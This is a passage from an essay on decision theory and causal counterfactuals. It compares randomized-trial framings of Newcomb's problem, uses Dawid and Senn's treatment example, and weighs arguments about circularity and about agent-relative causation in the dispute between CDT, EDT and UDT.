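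A trial measures what happens when someone imposes a treatment. Dawid and Senn distinguish the imposed treatment from the treatment the patient wants, which may help predict how the patient will do. In an example they take from Scott Mueller and Pearl, 49% of men recover if doctors treat everyone and 21% recover if doctors treat no one. When men choose for themselves, 70% choose treatment, and the recovery rate is 70% both among those who choose it and among those who don't. If the men in the trial and the men who choose are otherwise alike, these figures imply the following recovery rates.

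| | If treated | If not treated |
|---|---|---|
| The 70% of men who want treatment | 70% | 0% |
| The 30% who don't | 0% | 70% |
| All men | 49% | 21% |

A doctor who doesn't know what a patient wants should go by the bottom row and treat him. A man who knows that he doesn't want the treatment should refuse it. The trial result is correct, but it answers the doctor's question and not his. (Dawid and Senn doubt that the two sets of men would ever be alike enough in practice to combine the figures in this way.)

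Newcomb's problem could be tested in two randomized trials. In the first, after the predictor has filled the boxes, an experimenter tosses a coin for each participant to decide whether to tell them to take one box or both. If the predictor couldn't foresee the coin tosses, about the same share of each group has a full box, so the people who take both get $1,000 more on average. In the second, an experimenter randomly assigns people to two training courses before the predictor studies them. One course trains people to take one box and the other trains them to take both. The people trained to take one box average $990,000, and those trained to take both average $11,000.

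Both experiments are good, but they measure different things. The first measures the effect of imposing an act after the forecast, and the second measures the effect of imposing a disposition before it. Causalists will say the first is relevant because a person standing in front of the boxes can no longer affect the forecast. Their opponents will say that in the first experiment the coin breaks the link between what sort of person someone is and what they do, which is intact when people choose for themselves. More participants would make both results more precise but wouldn't show which experiment resembles a choice.

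### Is every justification circular?

All these tests use counterfactuals. For example, the claim that causalists would do better with another theory is about what would happen if they held it. Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, argues that this is unavoidable because counterfactuals can be justified only by using counterfactuals.

One answer is that any model that makes predictions can also handle counterfactuals. Leong thinks such a model already needs counterfactuals. Another reader replied that prediction and counterfactual reasoning share a mechanism, since a model calculates an output from an input in the same way whether the input describes something that will happen or something that might have happened. This seems right about the calculation, but "I take both boxes" isn't a complete input for a model of Newcomb's problem, because it leaves out whether the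 opaque box is full.

The same reader saw no deep puzzle in why agents with limited information consider several possibilities. Even an agent that knew everything could do so by using a simplified model, but the possibilities it considers depend on which facts the model omits. In the three-bit world, an agent that forgets only its action will still believe that the box is full. If it also forgets its make-up and what is in the box, it can consider both lawful histories.

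Others would rather study how human brains handle counterfactuals. They doubt that good counterfactual reasoning is a special skill, separate from good reasoning in general. If someone says that the north pole would be in the centre if the Earth were a flat disk, we can tell this is silly from what we know about the Earth, without a theory of counterfactuals. Leong agrees that the brain's methods are worth studying, but only as a first step, since we would still have to work out which are good reasoning and which are biases.

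This circularity needn't rule out a test, since a theory can still fail one that it sets for itself. People can't defend logic without using logic either. Before the predictor makes its forecast, followers of CDT would pay to become people who take one box, but after the forecast they take both. EDT has the same problem when both boxes are transparent. Its followers would pay to commit to taking one box before they look, but they take both after looking. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that each side can explain the change. By the time of the choice, a follower of CDT can no longer causally influence the contents, and a follower of EDT can no longer produce evidence about them.

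An agent following UDT avoids this by keeping its starting credences. But that favours UDT only if an agent should keep choosing by those credences, which followers of CDT and EDT both deny.

### Is there anything to select?

Perhaps these tests fail because the question is a bad one. *Decisions are not about changing the world* proposes to replace decision theory with counting. You list the possible worlds, note how good and how probable each one is, and then find out which you live in. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has only two worlds, which match the two lawful histories of the three-bit world. A prisoner's dilemma between two identical reasoners also has two, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. This method seems to involve no causes or counterfactuals.

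The commenters mainly asked how to make the list. One noted that this is easy when someone describes the world as a function from the agent's policy to an outcome, but the real world doesn't come with such a description. The post's author answered that the post wasn't proposing a decision theory, since people can't affect which world they live in and can only observe it.

If so, the post offers no advice, and there is no selection rule because nobody is selecting anything. But the post also says that this way of thinking leads to better decisions, and it uses its lists of possible worlds to recommend some acts over others. Choosing which worlds to list requires a selection rule, which the post leaves unstated. In the termite letter problem, refusing comes out ahead because the post includes worlds where no letter arrives, even though the owner is already holding one. In the counterfactual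 mugging, where someone has already lost the toss, the post says that an agent who refuses to pay lives in a better world. This leaves out the worlds where the toss went the other way and people who would have paid are rich. So the post counts worlds that the agent has already ruled out in one problem and ignores them in the other.

Dawid's complaint is more limited. He and Senn object to a method for choosing treatments that Pearl developed with Mueller and others. As Dawid and Senn describe it, the method depends on whether a patient would recover with the treatment but not without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. They think a doctor needs to predict only the chance of recovery with treatment and the chance without it.

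Dawid and Senn use the same men to show what can go wrong. The treatment would save 49% of the men and prevent 21% from recovering. A cautious doctor might treat only when the chance of benefit is at least three times the chance of harm. Since 49 is less than 3 × 21 = 63, this doctor treats nobody and 21% of the men recover. A doctor who compares only the two predictions treats everybody and 49% recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how the first policy could be ethical.

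Dawid and Senn are right that the second doctor saves more people and never has to ask what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment. They also think it is pointless to imagine what we could do with information we don't have, even if the universe is deterministic. But their two predictions are each about what happens if someone intervenes to give or withhold the treatment. Once the doctor has treated a patient, the prediction for withholding treatment is about something that didn't happen. Dawid and Senn avoid comparing two outcomes for the same patient, but they still use intervention to select which counterfactuals to compare. An agent who treated taking a box as this kind of intervention would take both boxes.

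The philosophers Huw Price and Jenann Ismael tie causal counterfactuals to the standpoint of an agent. On such a view, creatures that never had to choose might have no use for the distinction between causing an event and being evidence for it. *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* argues that decision theory creates pressure to treat causation as partly subjective, and that Lewis recognized this pressure for chance but missed it for causation. It suggests that the causal facts in Newcomb problems may not be what orthodox causalists assume, and that this is why CDT and EDT appear to give different advice.

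If the view is right, whether an act is a good way to get the million is part of what determines whether it counts as a cause, so an agent can't first look up what the act causes and then use that to judge the act. Someone who thinks taking one box is an effective way to get rich could then say they were following CDT all along. That might end the dispute between the two theories, but people who take both boxes would still deny that taking one is an effective way to get rich. The two sides would now disagree about what causes what, and would need to decide what to hold fixed before they could answer that question.
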